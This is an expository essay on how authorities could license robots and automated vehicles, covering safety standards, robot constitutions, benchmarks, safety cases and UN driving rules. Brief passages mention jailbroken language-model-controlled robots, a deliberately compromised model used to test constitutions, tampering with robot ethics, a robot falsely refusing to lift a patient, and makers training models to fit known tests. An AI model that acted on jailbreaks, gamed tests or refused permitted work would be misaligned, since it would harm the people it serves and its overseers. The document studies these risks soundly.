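None of this covers the lifting robot. ISO (2025), which is Part 2, excludes lifting people, healthcare, household products and places open to the public. ISO 13482 is a closer match, since its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. ISO is preparing a second edition that covers service robots in personal and commercial use and considers physical contact between robots and people. According to *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), the final draft reached the approval stage in July 2025 and was still there in June 2026. The draft excludes medical uses, so it would not cover the lifting robot if the maker sold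 the robot as medical equipment.

### Why the safety channel is separate

A speed limit protects people only while the system that enforces it works. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, and engineers rate it by how rarely the system fails dangerously. A failure is dangerous if, for example, the robot keeps moving after somebody presses the emergency stop. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e, the highest. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SILs).

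Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the figures for a Siemens emergency stop that reaches performance level e. It has three parts, each with a calculated rate of dangerous failures:

| Part | What it does | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Registers that someone has pressed the button | 0.9 |
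| Evaluation | A safety controller decides to stop the machine | 5.0 |
| Reaction | Two heavy-duty switches cut the power | 1.45 |
| **Total** | | **7.35** |

One such system would run for about 15,000 years on average before failing dangerously. A hundred thousand of them running day and night would have about six dangerous failures a year.

Several features make the rate this low. Either switch can cut the power alone, so the machine fails to stop only if both switches fail. The system also monitors the switches and detects at least 99% of dangerous failures, so someone can replace a broken switch while the other still works. The designers must also show that a single cause, such as overheating, is unlikely to disable both.

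A comparable figure would be very hard to calculate for the main controller of a robot that interprets camera images and chooses its own movements. If the same computer both set and checked the speed of the lifting arms, one crash could cause the dangerous movement and disable the check. Engineers therefore give the check to a small, separate safety controller with its own way of stopping the motors. An authority can examine that controller closely, and the maker can update the main software without changing it.

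### When cutting the power is dangerous

Many safety channels, like the Siemens example, end with a switch that cuts the power. This is safe for most factory machines, which coast or brake to a standstill. The lifting robot can rely on brakes that hold without electricity, but brakes can't keep a walking robot balanced. Its motors have to keep correcting its posture, so cutting the power makes it fall over.

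A humanoid robot's safe state is standing upright, which requires power and working software. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap". Prather and Keller surveyed humanoids that averaged 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight, and they warn that a humanoid could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

Even with the power on, a humanoid can't always stop at once. If it has one foot in the air, it generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and braking too sharply can knock it over. The time it needs to stop safely therefore depends on where it is in its stride, and the separation formula has to use the longest such time.

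In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens reported on how far ordinary factory safety equipment could control such a robot. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid carry a one-inch cube between two points in a 3-by-1.5-metre workspace. A conveyor enclosed most of the space, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through, guarded the open side. If someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless signal to the robot, and software on the robot commanded it to halt and stay balanced. The robot also had to stop if it lost the wireless signal.

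The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, and the rest of the signal's journey normally added up to about 110 more. The robot then needed between 0.3 and 1 second to reach a balanced stand. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, which appears to assume the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. The system permits a wireless delay of up to 192 milliseconds, which would make the total nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, not counting any distance the robot walks towards them. In a workspace this small, shortening the robot's stopping time would help far more than a faster light curtain.

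The researchers also cut the connection in four ways, three times each, by switching off or disconnecting equipment. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, without falling. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a better than one in four chance of passing all twelve trials. Ding and colleagues left measurements of stopping distance at different speeds, and of false alarms, to a later study.

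The researchers do not claim that the whole system meets performance level e or SIL 3, the rating of the Siemens emergency stop under IEC 62061. Established methods can rate the light curtain and the safety controller, but nobody has established a failure rate for the software that keeps the robot upright, and the robot's computer is not safety-rated hardware. The researchers also excluded the robot's own laser-based obstacle detection from the safety case because they had not established that it was reliable or independent of the rest of the robot. On this evidence, a government could license a humanoid for an enclosed workspace, where a fall would hit nobody, much sooner than for a bedroom.

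ISO is developing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, it is needed because the standards for driverless industrial trucks exclude these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 leaves out industrial workplaces. The standard was still a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a German listing, gives January 2026 as the start of a parallel European project. By June 2026 ISO was consulting on a committee draft, several stages short of publication.

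The draft covers robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It would not cover a humanoid sold to the woman's family.

### A harm the standard left out

A robot can satisfy every limit in a standard and still cause a harm that the standard does not cover. For example, the European safety standard for robotic lawnmowers requires the blades to stop when something lifts the machine, but it has no test for hedgehogs, which feed on lawns at night.

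In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues ran 18 models of robotic lawnmower into dead hedgehogs from Danish rescue centres. They tested each model 12 times, using hedgehogs from four weight classes in three positions. None of the mowers, even those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected the smallest hedgehogs at all.

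In 36 trials, a mower passed over one of these small hedgehogs without visibly injuring it, and the researchers left those trials out of their analysis. In 45 of the remaining 180, the blades injured the body, sometimes cutting off a limb. Seven models caused no such injuries. One Honda mower caused them in eight of its nine counted trials, while another Honda caused none in twelve. In some collisions, the hedgehog lifted the front of the mower and this stopped the blades in time, as the standard is meant to ensure. In others, the blades kept turning.

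These results show how easily a design rule could go wrong. Mowers with collision sensors, which a legislator might reasonably think of requiring, injured the hedgehog in 39% of trials, compared with 14% for mowers that detected collisions through the wheel motors. The sensors probably didn't cause the injuries, since the machines differed in many other ways. Mowers with blades that fold away when they hit something hard caused injuries in 14% of trials, compared with 54% for those with fixed blades. But Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) ran new tests on 19 models in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, and found no clear effect of any feature they examined after allowing for the hedgehog's height and other differences between models.

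They therefore proposed a performance test in which a mower would run at dummies of two heights, one 7 centimetres and the other at least 10, because height was the best predictor of injury. Each dummy would face the mower in three positions, 20 times each, for a total of 120 trials. The mower could carry a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it never did more than nudge a dummy or flip it over.

More trials make the test much more likely to detect a dangerous mower. A mower that injures one hedgehog in twenty would get through 12 trials without an injury more than half the time, but through 120 only about once in 500. The test would still depend on a realistic dummy, which was not finished when Rasmussen and colleagues published their proposal. The experiments with dead animals can't show how many living hedgehogs meet a mower, or how many get out of its way.

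## Limits on what the robot decides to do

A robot can stay within every limit on speed and force and still do something dangerous. Suppose the woman has a feeding tube that runs to a stand on the far side of the bed. If the lifting robot carries her gently to her chair, it will pull the tube out. An inspector wouldn't find this danger with a force gauge, because the mistake was to start the lift at all. To prevent it, the robot needs a constraint that depends on what is happening in the room.

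*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this "semantic safety". Its examples include keeping soft toys off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Nobody could list every such rule, so starting with a few general ones is appealing.

### Why Asimov's laws fail as specifications

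The best-known general rule is Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An engineer would soon get stuck trying to build this rule into the lifting robot.

The law doesn't define harm. The robot's padded arms will sometimes bruise the woman. If a bruise counts as harm, the robot can never lift her, but if only broken bones count, it may handle her roughly. Sermanet and colleagues had the same problem when they used an AI model with a camera to check instructions against written rules. The model flagged cutting a banana because one rule protected fragile items, and cutting an egg because another protected living things. The researchers called the banana objection a failure of common sense, but the egg objection a moral judgement on which people disagree.

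The inaction clause sets no limit on the robot's duty to prevent harm. Someone in the woman's town is probably in danger right now, and a robot that could help would break the first law by staying in her bedroom. The robot might also have to take away her cigarettes. A human carer's job, by contrast, limits whom she has to help and when.

The robot's duties can also conflict. Asimov's ranking of his laws doesn't help when the first law conflicts with itself. Lifting the woman might crack a rib, while leaving her in bed might give her pressure sores. Sermanet and colleagues imagine a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it may not injure the patient. Laws of different rank can also deadlock. In Asimov's story *Runaround*, a robot circles a pool of fuel because its orders to fetch the fuel and its duty to protect itself cancel out.

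All of this assumes that the robot can predict the consequences of its actions. The woman may faint when she sits up, or grab the bedside table halfway through the lift. A robot that can't foresee these possibilities can't obey the law, however clearly the law is written.

*Law-abiding robots?* (Sandberg, 2016) comments on a draft of the European Parliament's resolution, which held that nobody could convert Asimov's laws into machine code. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, replied that engineers can still build parts of a legal or moral code into software. He also concluded from Asimov's stories that rigid rules don't guarantee predictable behaviour, especially in machines that learn. Engineers have tried at least three ways of building parts of such a code into software.

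### Filtering the planner's commands

One design puts a filter between the planner, the software that chooses actions, and the motors. The roboticist Ronald Arkin called his version an ethical governor and intended it for armed robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe his work as simulation-based and founded on formal logic. In the lifting robot, a filter of this kind would work roughly as follows:

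1. The planner proposes an action, such as raising the arms.
2. Sensors and software describe the situation in statements that are either true or false, such as "a tube connects her to the stand".
3. The filter compares the action and the situation with its rules, one of which is "never raise the arms while a tube connects her to anything outside the bed".
4. If no rule forbids the action, the filter passes it to the motors. Otherwise it blocks the action and may ask the planner for another.

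Current systems still use this arrangement. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes one called Safety Chip, which checks proposed actions against rules about time and order, then blocks violations and prompts the planner again. Such a rule might forbid the arms from rising until someone has fastened the strap.

An examiner can read these rules and test them one by one, which is a great advantage. But the filter depends on the description in step 2 being accurate. If the camera misses a transparent tube against a white sheet, the filter will apply its rule correctly to a false description and allow the lift.

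A filter also needs a rule for each hazard. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) finds that filters work well against explicit hazards but struggle when a change in the home makes a harmless instruction dangerous. For example, "Help her into the chair" becomes dangerous if a cat jumps onto the seat. Blocking the action ends the task, which doesn't help if the robot is already holding the woman in the air.

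### Simulating an action before taking it

Instead of relying on a rule for each hazard, a robot can simulate what each possible action would lead to and avoid the worst outcomes. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a small robot that did this, using what they called a consequence engine. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain it with a robot and a human who is walking towards a hole. The engine simulates each action the robot could take and scores the danger to both of them, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

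| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a low-speed collision is less dangerous for the human than a fall. The rule resolves one of the conflicts in Asimov's first law by allowing a small injury to prevent a large one, but only because the designers have already assigned danger scores of 4 to a collision and 10 to a fall.

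In the experiments, small wheeled robots stood in for the humans, and the hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres across. The stand-ins could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half-second it could simulate about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each.

When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route, blocked the stand-in and turned it aside in every run. The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once, from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot saved both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times.

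The failures came largely from indecision. Winfield (2025) explained that the robot could change its choice every half-second, so it sometimes turned from one stand-in to the other until it was too late to reach either. Small differences in starting times and positions often decided the result, because they made the engine detect danger to one stand-in before the other. A robot that picked one at random and stuck with it would probably have done better. An examiner who tested the robot with only one stand-in in danger would have given it a perfect score.

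Prediction was also much easier in the experiments than it would be in a bedroom. A tracking system in the laboratory supplied everyone's position, and a laptop ran the simulation. The stand-ins went straight ahead unless something blocked them, which is much easier to simulate than the movements of a frightened woman halfway out of bed. The researchers programmed the layout in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in it.

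Mathematical proof can show that the robot will choose the least bad of the outcomes it predicts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes how the engine intercepts the robot's choice of action. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers verified a version of the engine in which they replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. A proof like this can't show that the predictions are right, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that validating the robot's choices takes expensive and careful experiments.

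Winfield later argued, in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, that unscrupulous people might tamper with a robot's ethics, and that this risk raised serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. His worry seems right for a licensing authority too, because someone who corrupts a constraint that can choose among actions gains much more influence over what the robot does than someone who corrupts a brake that can only stop the arms.

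### Giving the robot written principles

Roboticists who were asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws objected that the laws were in English, which nobody could turn into code. That obstacle has mostly gone, because a robot foundation model, a large model trained on varied data to turn images and instructions into robot actions, can take written rules as part of its input. DeepMind calls a set of these rules a robot constitution. People wrote an early one by hand, and Sermanet and colleagues later developed a way to generate constitutions from pictures and accident reports.

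The process starts with a photograph of an ordinary home or office. One AI model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and another edits the picture. The first model then writes instructions a robot might receive there, some harmless and some not, along with rules to prevent the bad outcomes. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software merges thousands of rules into a shorter list, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. It can also amend a rule by inventing a case where the rule gives the wrong answer, rewriting the rule to cover that case, and repeating these steps. People are supposed to review the result before a robot uses it.

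To use a constitution, the robot's software puts the text in front of each request and asks the model whether an instruction would violate it. Sermanet and colleagues measured how often the model's verdicts matched those of human judges. They also set up a version of the model to judge badly on purpose, as a stand-in for one that somebody had compromised. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024:

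| Constitution | Agreement, normal model | Agreement, compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

(The model without a constitution answered a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, which put it at a disadvantage.)

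Amending Asimov's laws made them worse. The amendments added sensible qualifications, such as minimising harm where some harm is unavoidable, but a model with bad judgement can misapply them. Specific rules work better because a compromised model would interpret a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" much as a sound one would. But the most successful constitution was about 300,000 characters long, the length of a short novel, and the robot's model would have to process it before each decision.

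Even the best scores leave many errors. On questions drawn from hospital injury reports, six generated rules raised the model's agreement with human judges from 89.7% to 94.7%, so it still disagreed with them on about one question in nineteen. Using Asimov's laws instead lowered agreement to 87.6%. Sermanet and colleagues warn that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees.

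Because researchers have jailbroken robots controlled by language models, Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a physically separate module that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's body. They did not build the module, but they tested the idea by having a second model check seven dangerous driving commands. The second model caught five without a constitution or extra instructions, and all seven with some constitutions. This is promising, but seven commands is a small test. A checker that missed one dangerous command in five would still catch all seven about a fifth of the time.

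### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

DeepMind tests these abilities with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. The first version, from March 2025, supplied the questions for the constitution experiments. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0 that September, with three kinds of test:

- **Injury:** 319 written scenarios based on American hospital reports. The model has to say what injury is likely, how severe it would be, and whether a proposed action would make things better or worse.
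- **Video:** 287 short generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous. The model has to recognise the danger and find the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury.
- **Constraints:** 164 pairs of a picture and a physical limit. One limit allows a robot to lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, and the model has to point to the objects it may lift.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of the time, identified the likely type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at judging actions, where the best score was 74%. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment to intervene by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk 1.2 metres.

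The models did worst on physical limits, pointing to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The researchers chose pictures that contained a forbidden object, and pointing at a heavy box doesn't hurt anyone, so these are not accident rates. But they show why a government shouldn't accept a written instruction in place of the lifting robot's 100-kilogram cut-off. A load sensor measures the weight, which the models had to estimate from pictures.

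Developers have since replaced all these models, and the scores can improve quickly. Jindal and colleagues needed only 200 extra training examples to get one of DeepMind's robot models to violate fewer limits than any competitor. That is good news for safety, but it also shows how easily a maker can prepare a model for a known test. DeepMind writes the ASIMOV benchmarks, generates much of their material with its own models, and has trained its robot models on similar questions, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025). A licensing authority would need test cases that the maker had never seen.

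*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks, and asks for human help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains for DeepMind's newest robot reasoning model in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work only after the area was clear.

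Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model in safety-critical work, including healthcare and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. The ban would almost certainly cover the lifting robot.

### What makes a constraint fit for a licence

An authority that allows a robot to be sold only if it has a certain safety constraint must be able to verify that the robot has the constraint and that the constraint works. The constraint therefore needs a stated scope, a repeatable test, and a known failure rate, and it must be independent of the model it limits.

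"The robot shall not harm anyone" is too broad, because an examiner can't tell which situations to test. "The robot shall not start a lift while a tube or cable connects the person to anything outside the bed" is much better. The maker should also state the conditions in which the constraint works, such as a minimum level of light. A family caregiver then knows that the robot may not detect a tube in the dark and that the constraint doesn't cover pets.

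A test is repeatable if another laboratory gets much the same result. It has to specify starting positions and include enough runs, because small differences changed who fell into the hole in the rescue experiments. It also has to assess what the robot does, not just whether it completes the task or gives a sensible explanation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites tests in which robot control models succeeded at more than 90% of simulated tabletop tasks but behaved unsafely in 18–28% of attempts. It also describes a system that mentioned the obstacles in its written reasoning but didn't account for them in its plans.

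Independence matters because a constraint inside the model can fail when the model does. When the researchers compromised Gemini with Asimov's laws as its constitution, its agreement with human judges fell by 20 percentage points. Engineers already keep safety controllers separate from the main controller for this reason. A separate checker that uses the same camera or similar training data is only partly independent, since both may miss the same transparent tube.

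Sandberg observed that designing for verification means giving up some capable methods, such as deep neural networks. An authority could limit this loss by letting the maker use any planner, but counting only constraints that meet all four requirements toward approval. The lifting robot could still have a constitution, which might well prevent some accidents, but the maker couldn't use it to justify leaving out a brake.

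### How a 1% miss rate adds up

The failure rate matters more than it may seem to a single household. Suppose 100,000 lifting robots together meet 1,000 hazardous situations a day, such as a tube still attached when a lift is due to start. Each robot then meets one about every 100 days. If its constraint misses 1% of them, a household can expect a miss about once in 27 years. The authority, which is responsible for the whole fleet, can expect:

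**1,000 hazardous situations × 1% = 10 misses a day, or 3,650 a year**

If one miss in twenty injures someone, that means about 180 injuries a year.

If a second checker has the same miss rate as the first and fails independently of it, both will miss the same hazard only once in 10,000 situations, or about once every ten days across the fleet. But if half of each checker's misses involve tubes that neither can detect, the fleet will still have about five misses a day. The authority needs to test the two checkers together, because multiplying their separate miss rates could make the robot look fifty times safer than it is.

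The maker also has to show that the miss rate is as low as it claims. About 300 varied trials without a miss would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. Even a perfect score on the 164 cases in ASIMOV's constraints test would show only that the rate was below about 1.8%, and only for situations like those in the pictures. False alarms also need a limit, because a robot that keeps refusing to lift the woman for no reason gives her daughter a motive to disable the constraint.

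A maker may be able to avoid much of this testing by replacing the judgement with a measurement. For example, the tube's stand could have a connector that sends a signal while the tube is attached, and the safety controller could block the lift until the signal stops. An examiner could test that connector thousands of times in a week, but the robot would still need its vision system to detect the cat.

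## How a maker proves that a robot is safe enough

A fixed test works well for a brake. An examiner loads the lifting robot's arms with 100 kilograms, cuts the power at several heights and measures how far the arms sink. One power failure is much like another, so arms that hold through 300 of them will very probably hold through the next.

A robot that delivers groceries along pavements is much harder to examine this way. An authority could stage forty encounters, with a pushchair, a cyclist, a loose dog and so on, and the robot might pass them all. It could then meet a man in town carrying a large mirror, in which its camera sees only empty pavement. If the robot failed one of the forty encounters, the maker could correct that single fault and try again, but the robot would be hardly any safer on the street.

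Alternatively, the maker can operate the robot in real situations until its safety record is convincing, but this takes a very long time for rare, serious harms.

### How far a car must drive without a death

Suppose that driverless cars cause *R* deaths per mile on average, and that each mile carries the same small risk, whatever happened on the miles before. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Rn*). An authority that wants 95% confidence asks for a record so clean that cars with a death rate of *R* would have had only a 1 in 20 chance of achieving it:

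**e^(−*Rn*) = 1/20, so *n* = ln(20) / *R*, or about 3 / *R***

The same formula gives the 300 trials needed to show that a constraint misses fewer than 1% of hazards.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they caused no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If the fleet killed one person along the way, it would need about 435 million miles.

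The American death rate varies from year to year, but the required distance doesn't change much. The federal regulator's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance to about 250 million miles. It matters more which drivers the robot is compared with. The national rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and if careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, a maker needs about twice the distance to prove that its robot matches them.

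Strictly, the formula applies to one version of the software, so a maker that updated its software every month would never finish testing. Most of the code stays the same between versions, so some of the miles driven on the old version should count towards the new one, but an authority can't use the formula to work out how many.

A big enough fleet can cover 275 million miles quickly. The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. If each drove 250 miles a day, they would cover that distance in under five months. But they belong to different companies and run different software, so one company's miles are weak evidence of how safe another's cars are. And by the time a company has 8,000 cars on the road, it has already exposed the public to the risk it was trying to measure.

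Less serious events are easier to count because they happen more often. If human drivers have a certain kind of minor crash once every million miles, 3 million miles without one is enough to show that a maker's cars do no worse. A maker can therefore show early on that its cars rarely have minor crashes, but this is only indirect evidence about deaths, because the mistakes that cause minor crashes may differ from those that cause fatal ones.

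### A safety case for a delivery robot

No single kind of evidence is enough before the first sale, so the maker has to combine several in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the delivery robot, the safety case might start by claiming that the robot poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on the pavements of one town centre, in dry daylight, at up to 6 kilometres per hour. Those conditions are the robot's operational design domain.

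Nobody can test that claim directly, so the maker divides it by hazard. The robot might run into someone, roll into the road or catch fire, and each hazard needs a smaller claim of its own. The part about running into people could go like this:

- **Claim:** The robot stops before it touches a person standing in its path.
- **Argument:** It detects every person at a distance of at least 1.5 metres and can stop from full speed in about 1 metre, which leaves half a metre to spare.
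- **Evidence:** The robot detected the person in all 3,000 varied trials. In braking tests it took 0.2 seconds to react and then slowed by 2 metres per second every second, so it travelled 0.33 metres before braking and 0.69 metres while braking.
- **Assumption that would defeat it:** The pavement gives the wheels as much grip as the test track did.

On damp leaves, the brakes might slow the robot only half as fast. It would then need about 1.7 metres to stop, so it would still be moving at about 0.7 metres per second when it hit a person it had detected 1.5 metres away. The claim would be false even though every measurement in the case was correct. The maker could exclude leaf-covered pavements from the operational design domain, or lower the speed there to 4 kilometres per hour, at which the robot would stop in about 0.85 metres. Either way, it would need evidence that the robot can recognise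 leaves.

An examiner should also notice that the trials don't fully support the argument, which relies on the robot detecting every person. 3,000 trials without a miss show only that the robot probably misses fewer than one person in 1,000. A robot that passes 500 people a day could still miss about one every two days.

The list of hazards can be incomplete too. Suppose the robot detects a wheelchair user crossing the road towards it and stops, blocking the only dropped kerb and leaving her stuck in traffic. A list that covers only collisions, rolling into the road and fire would miss this hazard, and no amount of extra brake testing would reveal it.

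*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes a way to build cases like this more consistently for vehicles whose AI model takes instructions from the user. Its algorithm starts from a hazard analysis, picks suitable argument patterns from a library, and divides the goals by hazard, scenario or operating mode. The library includes patterns for refusing dangerous instructions and for carrying out safe ones. For the delivery robot, this would add a branch about a customer who tells it to hurry across a busy road. The method should help a maker avoid gaps between its hazard analysis and its argument, but the algorithm won't add a hazard, such as the dropped kerb, if the analysis left it out.

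### Making the maker defend its case in public

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *Developing Danger*, proposed a licensing procedure that gives outsiders a chance to find the dropped kerb. He called it delegating the safety case, and it has seven steps:

1. The maker documents its actual and planned design, testing and monitoring.
2. It presents this documentation publicly as a safety case.
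3. The agency and interested parties comment on the case.
4. The maker answers the comments publicly.
5. The agency determines that the maker has presented a reasonable safety case.
6. The maker certifies that its product adheres to the case.
7. The maker sells the product.

A group of wheelchair users could raise the issue of the kerb in step 3, and the maker would have to answer them before selling any robots.

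The procedure combines European type approval with American self-certification. An official judges the argument in step 5, and the maker vouches for the product in step 6. If the maker then fitted cheaper brakes that took twice as long to stop the robot, the robot would no longer match the safety case, and an investigator could show this by timing a stop. Smith also wanted the case to cover the product's whole life, including what the maker would do as it learned from robots already in use.

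Smith thought the case for licensing was strongest where a failure would do substantial and irreversible harm that money can't put right to people who aren't using the product. Pedestrians fit this description well, but the woman in the lifting robot's arms doesn't because she is its user, even though choosing to use the robot gives her little control over its brakes.

Publishing the safety case lets competitors read it, and answering every comment takes time that a small company may not have. Smith argued for publication mainly because regulators and the public would learn from it what a new technology can and can't do. That matters most for machines like delivery robots, where the agency starts out knowing much less than the maker.

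### The UN's rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems and built them around a safety case. The rules apply when a system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain. This includes systems that let the driver look away but may ask them to take over again (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The rules cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They probably don't cover a small pavement robot, but its maker would face the same problem of proving that it is safe enough.

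Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the rules for automated driving systems (ADS) relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on how a company manages safety, what its safety case contains and what happens on the road afterwards (meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026).

The proof starts with the company, which must run a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with regular internal and external audits, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which analysed the January draft. An auditor might ask who can stop a software update from being released, or how lessons from a crash reach the engineers working on the next model.

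The maker must then test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that none of these is enough alone. A simulator can run 275 million miles without endangering anyone, but it tests the car only against dangers that somebody has programmed. The maker must therefore show that the simulation is credible. For example, it could repeat its track tests in the simulator. If the real car needed 24 metres to stop and the simulated one needed only 20, the simulator would be overstating the car's safety. A proposal from two weeks before the vote, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require makers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools.

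The safety case brings this evidence together. It has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The January draft also required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but Sidley points out that it set no numerical performance requirements. The final amendments were mostly editorial, but they also changed data recording and what the system does when it can't continue driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

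The benchmark of a careful human driver is easy to understand but hard to apply. A test could check that the car slows down near a school, as a careful driver does. It is much less clear how an assessor should compare the two when the car brakes sooner than any human could but occasionally mistakes a shadow for a wall. The maker has to propose a comparison and defend it.

Cars must also carry a data recorder, so that investigators can learn what the system did before a crash. One amendment proposed in May, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have kept camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The suppliers' association CLEPA welcomed the rules overall, but warned in *Shaping the standard* (2026) that excessive recording would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. That objection may be fair for data that nobody would examine, but it is weaker for images of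 a collision, which may be the only way to learn whether the car detected the person it hit.

Makers must monitor their cars after the sale and report significant safety events to the authorities. Delegates disagreed about what counts as a failure. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would delete "collision" from the examples of failing to meet the requirements, because some collisions aren't the system's fault and others are unavoidable. That is true, but makers alone shouldn't decide which collisions those are.

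The campaign group Sentient Futures asked the drafters to include animals in the definition of a road user. The experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to consider the proposal further in July, after the vote. The robotic lawnmowers that failed to detect hedgehogs show why the definition matters, since a maker has little reason to gather evidence about a harm that the rules don't mention.

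### Two agreements and one starting date

The forum voted on the rules twice, once under each of two treaties with overlapping memberships. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the later treaty, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the rules | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
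| Members include | European Union, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it | Each country decides whether to put it into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |
| Approval counts in other member countries | Yes | No |
| Vote in June 2026 | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties voting | 13 countries in favour |

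The vote therefore changed nothing by itself in the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American car safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules, and to tell the forum why if it can't adopt them. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a requirement to argue that a risk is reasonable doesn't meet either condition.

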